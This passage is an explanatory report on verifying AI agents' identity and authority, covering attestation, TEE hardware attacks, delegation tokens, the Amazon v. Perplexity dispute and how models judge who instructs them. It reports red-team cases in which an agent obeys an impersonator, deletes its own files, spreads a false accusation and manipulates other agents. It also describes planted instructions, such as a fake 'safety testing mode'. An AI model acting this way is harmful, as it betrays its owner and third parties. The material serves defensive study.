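The reference may also be flawed. If the agency approved a biased model, every later record will still match it. Verifiers can read and judge published code, but reading billions of weights tells them very little, so somebody has to test the model and publish the results with its hash. Bicakci builds on earlier work that runs safety tests inside a TEE, which lets outsiders confirm that the results belong to a particular model, although the results cover only what the testers thought to try.

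### When the model is outside the TEE

An attestation report covers only what the chip or the measured code has hashed, which may not include the model at all. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the measured code was a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's messages and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Developers can advertise a guardrail without running it, so the researchers put publicly available guardrail code in a TEE at Amazon Web Services and made the agent work through it. The developer's own instructions to the agent stayed private.

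The researchers tested the system by changing a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the signed report 100 times and the agent's response 100 times. The verifier's checks caught every change. Running in the trusted execution environment (TEE) made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25 to 38% slower and raised the cost of renting a machine from about a cent to $0.192 an hour.

An agent with a valid proof can still cause harm. One of the guardrails, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in the researchers' tests, and the proof would be equally valid for those it missed. A dishonest developer could also study the public code and design an agent to get past it. Jin, Duan and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

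The agent's model (GPT-5.1) and Llama Guard both ran on outside services. The measured code determines which services the program calls, but the chip can't measure what those services run. A user who trusted the proof would also have to trust those services, and audits have found some services that appear to supply a different model from the one they name.

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes that the service sign a statement linking the customer's request to the response, so a reseller in between can't alter either without the customer noticing. This requires no special hardware, but Guan says it doesn't prove that an answer is true, that the service added no hidden prompt, or that any particular weights or hardware produced the answer. If the service is dishonest, or the customer trusts the wrong one, the signature shows only who signed. A company that replaced a model with a cheaper one under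 the same name could still use AEX on every answer and pass every check.

### Linking weights to their publisher

Attestation can give a verifier the hash of the weights on a distant machine, but it can't show who made them. Model signing provides that information. A developer hashes every file in a release, including the weights and settings, and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can then check who published it and whether the files are intact.

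A bank that never sees the files can't do this itself, but if the developer has signed the hash in the chip's report, the bank can trace an answer to a machine, the machine to a set of weights, and the weights to their publisher. This can work for secret models too, because a developer can publish a signed hash without publishing the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a published hash as the trusted starting point for checking how a cloud company has retrained a model on a customer's data.

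Any change to the weights changes the hash, so a host that stores a model at lower precision or trains it further must sign the new version itself, and the verifier must decide whether to trust the host as well. An old signature stays valid even after the developer finds a fault in the model, so verifiers also need a current list of withdrawn versions. Neither the developer's signature nor the chip's report shows who is running the model.

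### Proving the calculation itself

A zero-knowledge proof of inference is a mathematical proof, sent with an answer, that particular weights produced that answer from a particular input. The verifier can check it without seeing the weights and without having to trust a chip, its manufacturer or whoever maintains the machine. Such proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions, which new mathematics might overturn, as it might the assumptions behind signatures. They also show no more than attestation does about whether the model is honest.

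| Method | What it shows | What the verifier relies on | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEX | This service signed this answer to this request | The service's honesty and its key | Small |
| Model signing | This publisher released these weights | The publisher's key | Small |
| Remote attestation | A genuine chip loaded this code and these weights | The chip's maker and whoever guards the machine | 25–38% more time in the guardrail tests |
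| Zero-knowledge proof | These weights produced this answer from this input | Cryptographic assumptions | Up to 15 minutes for one token |

The last figure comes from Jin, Zhang and colleagues, who cite earlier work on a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take 25 hours if each token needed its own proof. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, places zero-knowledge proofs of inference among methods roughly five to ten years from deployment.

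Jin, Zhang and colleagues propose spot checks as a less demanding alternative. The provider runs the model at full speed on ordinary hardware and sends the customer hashes of the model's intermediate results. The customer later picks parts of the work at random, and a TEE recalculates them. Because each check covers only a few layers, the TEE never has to hold the whole model.

The protection depends on how much the provider cheats. Sixty random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching a provider that falsified 5% of the parts, but only a 6% chance if it falsified one part in 1,000. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching a provider that routinely cuts costs than one that falsifies a single important answer.

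### The hardware attacks of 2025 and 2026

Attestation depends on the chip's key staying secret. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that used cheap, home-made devices to get secrets out of trusted execution environments. A fourth attack, in 2026, needed no device.

| Attack | Finding | Access needed | Manufacturers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Attackers can read protected memory on Intel and AMD servers | Physical, with a device costing under €50 | Little concern, because it needs physical access |
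| WireTap (2025) | Attackers can extract the key behind reports from Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE | Physical, with equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Attackers can do the same on newer, fully updated Intel servers, and can extract secrets from AMD's TEEs | Physical, with equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no fix planned |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | Attackers can forge reports from one generation of AMD server chips | Control of the machine's software and firmware | AMD: first flaw fixed in 2021, no action on the second |

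The three 2025 attacks all use a small circuit board fitted between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says that the attack leaves no trace and that maintenance staff at a data centre would have enough access to carry it out. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment for WireTap can be bought second-hand.

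*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), by the same group as WireTap, did the most damage to attestation. The paper reports earlier estimates of around $170,000 for the cost of such equipment, but the group built theirs for less than $1,000. With a key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, they could sign reports for software that had no protection. They also passed the attestation check for Nvidia's protected GPUs while running the work outside any TEE.

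Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its TEEs are not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states the same position. The weakness is in how the processors encrypt memory, and Intel has indicated that an update can't change that on existing chips. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

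The 2026 attack is more worrying in one respect, because nobody has to open the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) demonstrates it on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first to support the company's current kind of TEE. The attacker needs full control of the machine's software and firmware. A server's operator normally has that control, and TEEs are supposed to withstand it. The attack lets them forge valid reports for any version of the firmware.

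AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first half of the attack as an old problem that newer firmware prevents. Shen and Qin record that AMD saw no need to act on the second half because it depends on the first. This offers little reassurance to a remote verifier, who can't tell from the report whether the machine has the fix if a forged report can claim any firmware version.

Shen and Qin also list two other software attacks from 2026 on AMD's TEEs, Fabricked and StackWarp, for which AMD has issued updates.

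### Why it matters who holds the machine

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes an attacker who, instead of breaking into the machine a verifier wants to talk to, breaks a machine of their own and passes it off as one in a secure data centre. An ordinary attestation report doesn't reveal the difference, because it establishes who made the chip but not who has it now. Anyone with a suitable server and about $1,000 of equipment can therefore deceive a verifier that accepts a report from any genuine chip.

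Some systems accept any genuine chip. Chuang and colleagues point to cryptocurrency networks that let a machine join from anywhere if its attestation report passes verification. Manufacturers designed server TEEs for data centres, where the operator provides physical security, but many users adopted them to avoid trusting the operator.

The same report can therefore be strong or weak evidence. If the machine is in a guarded building run by a company with nothing to gain from the deception, an impostor would need an insider's help. If it's in the claimant's office, the claimant has had the time and privacy needed to extract the key, so a valid report adds little to the claimant's word.

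Sakurai proposes that the organisation in charge of a machine sign a certificate for its chip's unique number. The verifier checks the report as usual and then confirms that the number in the report matches the one in the organisation's certificate. An attacker with a key from another machine would fail, because the manufacturer's certificate links each key to its own chip. In tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one meant for cloud companies.

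These schemes add the organisation to the verifier's trust roots. Sakurai assumes that nobody can physically attack the organisation's machines, so the certificate doesn't protect against a dishonest employee. The certificate is also of little use when the organisation is the claimant. If an AI company runs its model in its own building and certifies the chips itself, outsiders still depend on that company not to tamper with the hardware. A separate cloud company would be a better custodian, provided the AI company has no access to the machines.

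An AI agent can't fit a circuit board to a server by itself, so physical custody of the server is an obstacle even to a very capable agent. But the agent might persuade or pay somebody to fit the board, and the 2026 attack on AMD's chips required only software.

### What customers can get today

Few customers can request this kind of attestation report from the AI services they use. Ansari examined documents dated May 2026 from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, and rated attested inference "near-term", meaning the technology exists but needs roughly two or three years of integration or scaling up. Google and AWS rent out machines with TEEs, but neither offers attestation through its hosted-model service. Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs also support attestation, but none of the four companies makes GPU attestation available to customers of its model service. Ansari attributes this to the companies'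 product decisions rather than a lack of technology.

Ansari found no documentation of such a service from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic did publish a technical report on running models in TEEs in June 2025, but it describes an approach, not a service that gives customers reports they can check. Microsoft may be further ahead. Ansari's survey left out Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Bicakci describes a service there that runs a language model in a TEE and publishes which versions of the model, software and prompt it has approved.

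Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning. When a customer's program sends the reasoning back later in a conversation, the company can confirm that its own model wrote it. This protects the company's service from altered reasoning, but it doesn't let outsiders check which model produced the final answer. Certificates linking each answer to an input, a set of weights and a TEE would let them do so, but Ansari estimates that these need five to ten more years of research.

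The ratings are mainly one author's judgement. A second person rated seven of the survey's 20 methods and agreed on five. The ratings also mostly describe what is available from a company that cooperates. Ansari found none of the 20 methods adequate against a state that runs the model itself and is determined to deceive.

For now, a business that wants attestation can rent a machine with a TEE and run a downloadable model on it. Its customers could then check which weights produced the answers they received, but most of the strongest models can't be downloaded.

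## How can a claimed mandate be checked?

A shop that receives an order from an AI agent may know exactly which model wrote it but not whether any customer agreed to pay. The customer has to supply evidence of this agreement, usually a signed permission that the agent presents.

### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a customer called Ana wants her AI assistant to buy a printer.

1. Ana signs a permission with a key that her bank has already linked to her account. It allows the holder of the assistant's key to buy one printer for up to $300 before noon on Friday.
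2. On Wednesday the assistant finds a printer for $240. The shop sends a fresh random value, and the assistant signs that value and the order with its own key and sends them with Ana's permission.
3. The shop checks the signers. Ana's signature has to match the public key that the bank has on file, and the signature on the order has to match the assistant's key in the permission. A thief who had copied the permission but not the assistant's key would fail here.
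4. The shop checks the scope. The order is for one printer, and $240 is less than $300.
5. The shop checks the expiry date.
6. The shop asks the bank whether Ana has revoked the permission or the assistant has already used it. If not, the bank pays and marks the permission as used.

The shop can do most of this with the documents it has, but only the bank can answer the last question. If the shop can't reach the bank, it is in much the same position as Moctezuma, who had no one in Spain to ask about Cortés. Short expiry times help, because a permission that lasts an hour can be out of date for at most an hour.

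Some AI models refuse suspicious requests on their own, but not reliably. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated organisations whose agents send each other requests, and attacked them with and without formal checks. Without the relevant check, the agents stopped only 54% of requests with expired certificates, and 75% of requests where one organisation's certificate authority had vouched for another organisation's agent. Adding the check raised both figures to 100%. Across 14 kinds of attack, the full system raised the share stopped from 43% to 84% and added about 174 millionths of a second to each request. However, the simulation ran in a single program and tested revocation only for whole organisations, not for individual agents or permissions.

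### Why an agent should not use its owner's login

Many agents have no permission of this kind. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities. The rest ran them on shared access keys or on people's credentials.

An agent that logs in with Ana's password looks the same to the shop as Ana. RFC 8693, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, calls this impersonation and contrasts it with delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity while acting for someone else. The standard extends OAuth, which lets people give an app limited access to an account without handing over the password. OAuth uses tokens, short digital passes that a login server issues. Under RFC 8693, a token can identify both the principal, in a field labelled "sub" for subject, and the acting party, in a field labelled "act".

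| | Ana's login | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|
| Principal ("sub") | Ana | Ana |
| Acting party ("act") | Not shown | Ana's shopping assistant |
| What it allows | Anything Ana can do | Buying one printer for up to $300 |
| How Ana withdraws it | By changing her password | By cancelling this token |

With the delegated token, the shop can set different rules for agents and check its records to see who placed an order if something goes wrong. With Ana's login, a faulty agent's purchases look like her own. The token identifies the assistant only by the identity the login server has for it, so if the assistant starts to behave differently, the shop can't tell from the token which of the four levels of AI identity has changed.

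### A chain of three permissions

Ana's assistant may hand part of the job to another agent, which may hand part of it to a third. The basic rule is that each delegation may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. Otsuka and colleagues call this "scope attenuation". In symbols, where ⊆ means "is no wider than":

third permission ⊆ second permission ⊆ first permission

| Delegation | May buy | Limit | Expires |
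|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to her assistant | One printer | $300 | Friday, noon |
| Assistant to a price-comparison agent | One laser printer | $250 | Thursday, noon |
| Comparison agent to a checkout agent | One named model from one shop | $240 | Thursday, 10 a.m. |

The shop first checks Ana's signature on the first permission, which contains the assistant's key. It then checks that this key signed the second permission, which contains the comparison agent's key, and so on to the agent placing the order. Finally, it applies the strictest limit in the chain. If the comparison agent had written $400 in the last permission, a shop that read only that one would accept an order for $390, even though an earlier permission set a limit of $250.

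The narrowing rule doesn't prevent all overspending. The assistant could give two comparison agents $250 each. Each permission is narrower than Ana's, but together they allow $500. Neither shop would see anything wrong, so somebody who sees both orders, such as Ana's bank, has to keep a running total.

RFC 8693 only partly provides such a check. A token can list earlier agents in the chain, nested inside the entry for the current one. But the standard includes them only as background information, and requires the receiving service to base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current agent. The list is also only as reliable as the server that issued the token, because the earlier agents don't sign their own entries. This can work inside one company, where everybody trusts the same server, but Ana's three agents might belong to three companies, each with its own server.

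In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues judged that OAuth handled a single delegation well, but that no deployed standard let a verifier check a chain of several. Such checks can probably be fast enough. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a scheme by Prakash in which tokens carry a signed record of each delegation, and a service can verify a token in under a millisecond. It is harder to get companies to agree on a format and on whose signatures to accept.

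### The main proposals in late 2026

In an early proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an ID linked to information that other parties might need, such as a record of past incidents. Such an ID helps a shop work out what it is dealing with, but doesn't give the agent authority to buy anything.

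*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues including Chan, extends OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect to cover agents' authority. According to Nguyen and Husain's summary of the proposal, users can grant an agent narrow powers, revoke them later, and trace who is accountable for its actions. A delegation token links a token for the user to one for the agent.

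Another proposal, Web Bot Auth, has an agent's operator sign the agent's web requests. The internet company Cloudflare has promoted it, and an IETF working group has taken it up. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in a similar way in 2025. A shop can then tell that a request came from OpenAI's agent, but not which customer the agent is acting for or what that customer allowed.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal. It uses signed documents called mandates. A customer who is present signs the final basket and price, while one who wants the agent to buy something later signs the conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. Another mandate lets the payment network see that an agent took part. AP2 comes closest of all these proposals to Ana's signed permission, but it covers only payments,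 not actions such as cancelling a medical appointment or sharing a file.

The IETF's WIMSE work on identities for running programs and an existing system called SPIFFE are the most mature parts of the field. Otsuka and colleagues rate them as ready for use, but they deal only with identity. A broader draft called AIMS combines existing standards to cover an agent's whole lifecycle. In April 2026 it was still an individual submission with unfinished security sections.

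NIST is at an earlier stage. One of its centres published a concept paper on agent identity, and another launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the concept paper identifies five areas to work on but gives no guidance on how to build anything.

| Proposal | Backers | What a shop could check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDs for AI systems | Academic and policy researchers | Which instance it is dealing with | Authority |
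| Authenticated delegation | Academic researchers | The user, the agent and the agent's limits | Whether an allowed act is what the user wanted |
| Web Bot Auth | Cloudflare, with an IETF working group | Which company runs the agent | The customer and the mandate |
| AP2 | Google and payment companies | A signed basket, or conditions signed in advance | Anything except payments |
| WIMSE and SPIFFE | IETF working group and cloud engineers | Which running program sent the request | Authority |
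| AIMS | Authors of an individual IETF draft | Identity and authority together, once finished | Parts of its own security design |
| NIST's work | US government | Nothing yet | Instructions for building a system |

A company could combine several of these, but they don't fit together easily. Otsuka and colleagues found that commercial products use incompatible credentials, trust roots and delegation rules. In November, Nguyen and Husain reported that they had found no design that combined identity, trust between organisations, attestation of the model and its instructions, permission checks and a tamper-evident record. They had a reason to stress this gap, since they were introducing a design to fill it, but the earlier survey had reached much the same conclusion. Their system is also incomplete, because it attests an agent's configuration when a request first enters the network but doesn't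 repeat that check for agents further along the chain.

### What Ana signed and what she meant

Even a complete standard would leave the most difficult problem unsolved. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández put the first part of it as a formula, in which the crossed arrow means "does not imply":

Ana delegated a power to the agent ⇏ this particular request is authorised

Ana may have let the agent buy office supplies, for instance, while her employer's policy forbids orders from a certain country. They propose that the agent attach a zero-knowledge proof to each request. The proof would show, without revealing private details, that the agent holds the right secret, that the proof belongs to this request and these circumstances, and that the request satisfies the policy. If the proof weren't tied to the request, an agent could reuse the proof for a permitted purchase to justify a different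 one. Their prototype implements only some of this, and does not yet tie the proof to the circumstances. They also note that an agent may carry out a different action from the one the verifier approved.

They relate this to an old problem called the confused deputy. The programmer Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record statistics. A user asked it to save some output under a name that happened to belong to the company's billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user had permission to run the compiler, but nobody had given the user permission to destroy the bills. An AI agent that follows instructions planted in a web page similarly uses Ana's authority to do what a stranger wants.

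A policy check can't fully solve this, because it covers only what somebody has written down. Ana's permission allows any printer under $300. The assistant could buy one that doesn't work with her computer, or one whose maker pays the assistant's developer a commission, and the purchase would pass every check. She could add more conditions, but she would have to think of each one in advance. Otsuka and colleagues list five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes, including checking an agent's actions against its principal's intent. They argue that engineering alone won't close them.

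Ana may also have signed because somebody deceived her, as impostors deceived the executives at Fideuram. If a false product page or a misleading summary from her own assistant persuaded her to approve paying $300 for a printer worth $40, her signature is still valid.

Both problems get worse as the agent becomes more capable. A weak agent that stays within its limits will mostly make obvious mistakes. A very capable one with aims of its own could choose whatever suits it best from everything the permission allows. It could also draft the permission for Ana to sign, including terms whose consequences she would not foresee.

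### Limiting the harm without knowing the agent

One reply is that the shop and the bank don't need to know what the agent is or what it wants, provided that it can't do much damage. The most Ana can lose is roughly:

limit per purchase × number of purchases allowed − money recovered

If Ana authorises one purchase with a limit of $300, she can't lose more than $300, whether the agent is honest, faulty or an impostor. The number of purchases matters as much as the limit, because a fast agent allowed $50 per purchase with no overall maximum could make 10,000 purchases and spend $500,000. The cap should also apply to Ana's account rather than to each agent, so that a hundred copies of her assistant share one $300 budget. If a bank gave every new agent its own allowance, a claimant able to create thousands of agents could exceed the cap.

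Fresh confirmation means asking the principal again before the agent does something important. Meta's Muse, an assistant released in September 2026, has its own payment card but stops to ask before it spends money or sends an email, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*. This lets Ana catch mistakes she recognises, but an agent that writes the question itself can mislead her. A message from her bank that shows the shop and the price is safer because it reaches her through a second channel. Confirmation also takes time and attention, and somebody who receives fifty requests a day may stop reading them. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that asking people to approve each step can keep up with autonomous agents. It therefore makes sense to save confirmation for large or unusual purchases.

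If a bank holds an unusual payment for a day, or the shop accepts returns, Ana can undo an unwanted purchase. But she can't take back a medical record that the agent has sent to a stranger, and a spending limit wouldn't have prevented the disclosure. To prevent such harms, an organisation can restrict which actions the agent may take. Nguyen and Husain's system checks each use of a tool and has rules for writing to another organisation's data, repeating a transaction and reading records in bulk.

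These measures also restrict honest agents. For example, a low limit stops an honest agent from making a large purchase that Ana wants. The measures work best for routine shopping. They are less useful for managing a company's finances, because an agent that can do that job can also do serious harm.

### When the law treats a claimed mandate as real

Under the American legal doctrine of apparent authority, a human agent's unauthorised act can bind the principal if the other party reasonably believed that the agent had authority, and that belief came from something the principal said or did. Suppose Ana tells a shop that a human assistant places her orders, then privately lowers the assistant's limit to $100. The shop can probably hold her to a $240 order from the assistant, because nobody told it about the new limit.

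An agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. The statement "Ana sent me" is not enough, but a permission with Ana's signature might be, since it comes from her. Shops therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to ask for something the principal has signed.

How the doctrine applies to software is less clear. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as tools, not legal agents. A court might therefore treat an AI assistant's order as Ana's own act and reach a similar result without the doctrine. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents.

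### Amazon v. Perplexity

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity has tested whether an agent must identify itself. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person. In the complaint, as quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon says that its terms require agents to identify themselves and that Perplexity labels Comet's activity as coming from the Google Chrome browser.

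Amazon won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw it out on 4 August. The main American law against hacking applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains how the judges applied it. Comet runs on the user's computer. Its assistant sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon. A similar claim under Californian law failed for the same reason.

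The ruling doesn't give agents a general right to stay anonymous. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, emphasises how narrow it is. The judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now sue the customers who use such agents.

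The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The hacking claim has failed for now, and the courts have yet to decide whether a website's terms can oblige an agent to identify itself.

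Amazon had also started blocking Meta's Muse the evening before. It complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords and had declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking the store's terms. Amazon could evidently recognise at least some of Muse's visits without Meta's help.

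A delegated token or a signed web request would give Amazon the disclosure it wants, but would also make agents easier to block. Amazon argues that outside companies should respect its decision about whether to deal with their agents, so a developer that expects Amazon to refuse has little reason to adopt either method.

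## How does an AI system check who is giving it instructions?

Amazon wants to know which agent is visiting its shop and whom that agent works for. The agent likewise needs to know who is sending it instructions, but it usually has less evidence. It can't see a face, and it can't call back on a known number unless somebody has given it a phone and the number. The AI is then the verifier, and the claimant may be a customer, a stranger, a more capable agent or the company that trained the AI.

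### What reaches the model

A language model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. OpenAI (2025) describes five labels in the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. "System" marks messages from OpenAI, "developer" marks those from a company building a product on the model, and "user" marks those from people using the product. "Assistant" marks the model's earlier words, and "tool" marks the output of programs such as a web browser. The application sets these labels. The "user" label therefore shows how the software sorted a message but doesn't identify who typed it, and the model may not even be able to determine whether there is a user separate from the developer.

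The model's own earlier messages are no more reliable as evidence. Developers can send any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, so a transcript in which the model appears to have confirmed someone's identity doesn't establish that it did. ChatGPT's software also drops some of the earlier text from long conversations.

It is hard for a model to use the checks that work for a bank. A model with no memory of earlier sessions can't keep track of which challenges it has already used, and its operator can return it to an earlier state and try again. If a model rejects a certain false claim 99% of the time, an operator who restarts it 100 times, with an independent chance of success each time, has a 63% chance of getting at least one acceptance. The model in that session will have no record of the failed attempts. The model could use a separate program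 to check a digital signature, but the result comes back as a message, which the operator can alter.

Whoever runs the model therefore controls the channel and all the witnesses, which is the greatest of the three powers a claimant can have. An ordinary outsider can write only where the software allows. Good checks against outsiders are possible, but agents and the software around them have often lacked such checks.

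### The copied display name

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe how twenty AI researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave over two weeks in February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging apps, files and other tools. Each had an owner, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. One of them, Ash, used the model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher called Chris.

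A researcher who was not Ash's owner repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Each Discord account keeps a permanent user ID, and Ash refused again after noticing that the ID was still the researcher's.

The researcher next opened a new private channel under the same false name. From there, Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation or its own warnings about this person. It accepted the researcher as Chris based on the name and the tone of the messages. It then followed the researcher's instructions to shut down the system and delete the files that held its memory, its tool settings, its character and its records of the people it had dealt with. The researcher also renamed it and gave somebody else administrative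 access.

Ash could compare the false Chris with the same account's earlier messages in the first channel, but had nothing to compare him with in the second. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent Discord ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent can check it in every channel. They call this a partial remedy because it works only within Discord, and an agent may also take orders by email or through services without stable IDs. They think an agent that relies on the identity people present will stay vulnerable unless it verifies that identity with cryptography or more than one factor. Even within Discord, checking the ID would not expose someone who had taken over Chris's account.

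One successful impersonation shows that the weakness existed, but not how common such failures are. Several researchers had tried to pose as the owner and failed before one of them succeeded. The team had also given the agents unusually free access to their machines and had not followed OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people message an agent directly. A carefully configured agent would have been less exposed.

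After the two weeks, another researcher used the same method to pose as Chris and told Ash about an invented emergency in which a named person was threatening Ash's owner and others. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list and to others, and within minutes people were asking the researcher about it. Recipients could have confirmed that the email came from Ash, but they could not have learned from this who had ordered it.

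Ash also obeyed people who weren't posing as anyone else. It disabled its own email client to protect a made-up secret at the request of a researcher who was not its owner. Checking identity doesn't help if an agent lets strangers do things that only its owner should be allowed to do.

### Software that trusted a name

In Ash's case, the model made the mistake, but in June 2026 IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* reported a similar mistake in OpenClaw itself. Owners can give OpenClaw a list of people who may control the agent. Five flaws led it to identify those people by display name instead of permanent ID, so an attacker who used an approved person's name could take control of the agent.

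OpenClaw's developers had already fixed the problem for the messaging service Telegram, but it remained in the connections to other services, including Slack and Microsoft Teams. The security engineer Philip Garabandic found the five flaws with an AI tool that looked for repeats of OpenClaw's earlier weaknesses. The developers have since switched to matching permanent IDs.

A more careful model might have saved Ash, but it probably would not have helped much here, because the software had already accepted the sender as a trusted person. Similarly, a strict check in the software can protect a model that is easily fooled. A signed delegation token would give the software better evidence to check than a name.

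### A rulebook that a stranger could edit

An outsider can also gain authority without claiming to be anyone. In another *Agents of Chaos* case, a researcher who didn't own Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file and treated the document as a source of rules, but the researcher could still edit it.

The researcher later added "holidays" with special instructions. On one of them, Ash was supposed to test the other agents' security by trying to get them to shut down. Ash refused about half the time. After each refusal, the researcher reworded the instructions, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, until Ash complied. It sent manipulative emails to another agent and removed people from the server because their names were on a list of banned members. It also gave other agents the link and explained the document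 to them without being asked.

Ash had accepted the document once and didn't notice that somebody had changed it. A hash of the original version would have revealed the change, but not whether Ash should have accepted a stranger's rules. By explaining its refusals, Ash also helped the researcher find wording that worked.

### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI tries to deal with such cases by giving every instruction a level of authority. If two instructions conflict, the higher level wins.

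| Level | Source | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI | Root |
| Developer | The company building the product, or defaults in the Spec | Root and system |
| User | The person using the product, or defaults in the Spec | Root, system and developer |
| Guideline | Weaker defaults in the Spec | Any of the above, even by implication |
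| No authority | The model's earlier messages, tool outputs, files, images and quoted text | Not applicable, unless a higher level grants it authority |

A message's authority depends on the channel it arrives through, not its stated author. Instructions on a web page that are attributed to OpenAI reach the model as tool output, so the model should treat them as information. A user also cannot gain root authority by pasting in a "new" Model Spec, because the model should follow only the version it was trained on.

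The ranking works best when the model doesn't have to decide whether a claim is true. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model receives a system message about a special "safety testing mode" in which it should ignore all safety rules. The model should follow its root rules even if the message is genuine, because no system message can suspend them.

Checking who is giving instructions works less well when a user deliberately gives a document authority. Coding agents, for instance, are supposed to follow the instruction files in a project. OpenAI gives the example of a user who tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company's internal website, unaware that an attacker has changed them to weaken login protection and give outside accounts administrator access. OpenAI wants the assistant to notice that an IT department would be unlikely to ask for this, and to check with the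 user before changing anything.

This is a content test, like the one in Deuteronomy 13. It catches instructions that look wrong but misses harmful ones that look ordinary, and a more capable attacker would be better at writing those. The follow-up question to the user is a more reliable defence, provided the attacker can't answer it and the user understands it. OpenAI concedes that without clear formatting, it can be extremely difficult for a model to distinguish planted instructions from the developer's own.

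Instructions from other agents raise the same problem. OpenAI says an assistant that delegates work must make sure its sub-agents keep to the limits the user agreed to, including any later order to stop. But a sub-agent may know those limits only from the agent that gave it the work. If that agent is more capable and misstates them, the sub-agent needs evidence that comes from the user. The label on a message may not provide this evidence, since a program that passes on an agent's message as a "user" message gives it a user's authority.

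These details come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI announced a reorganised version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged", with the Spec still the only source of root instructions. The new version adds that a model shouldn't get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden task or acting indirectly.

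Models don't always follow these rules. In OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance with the Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests also cover matters such as tone, so these figures don't measure how well the models resist impostors.

### What Anthropic tells Claude about messages in its name

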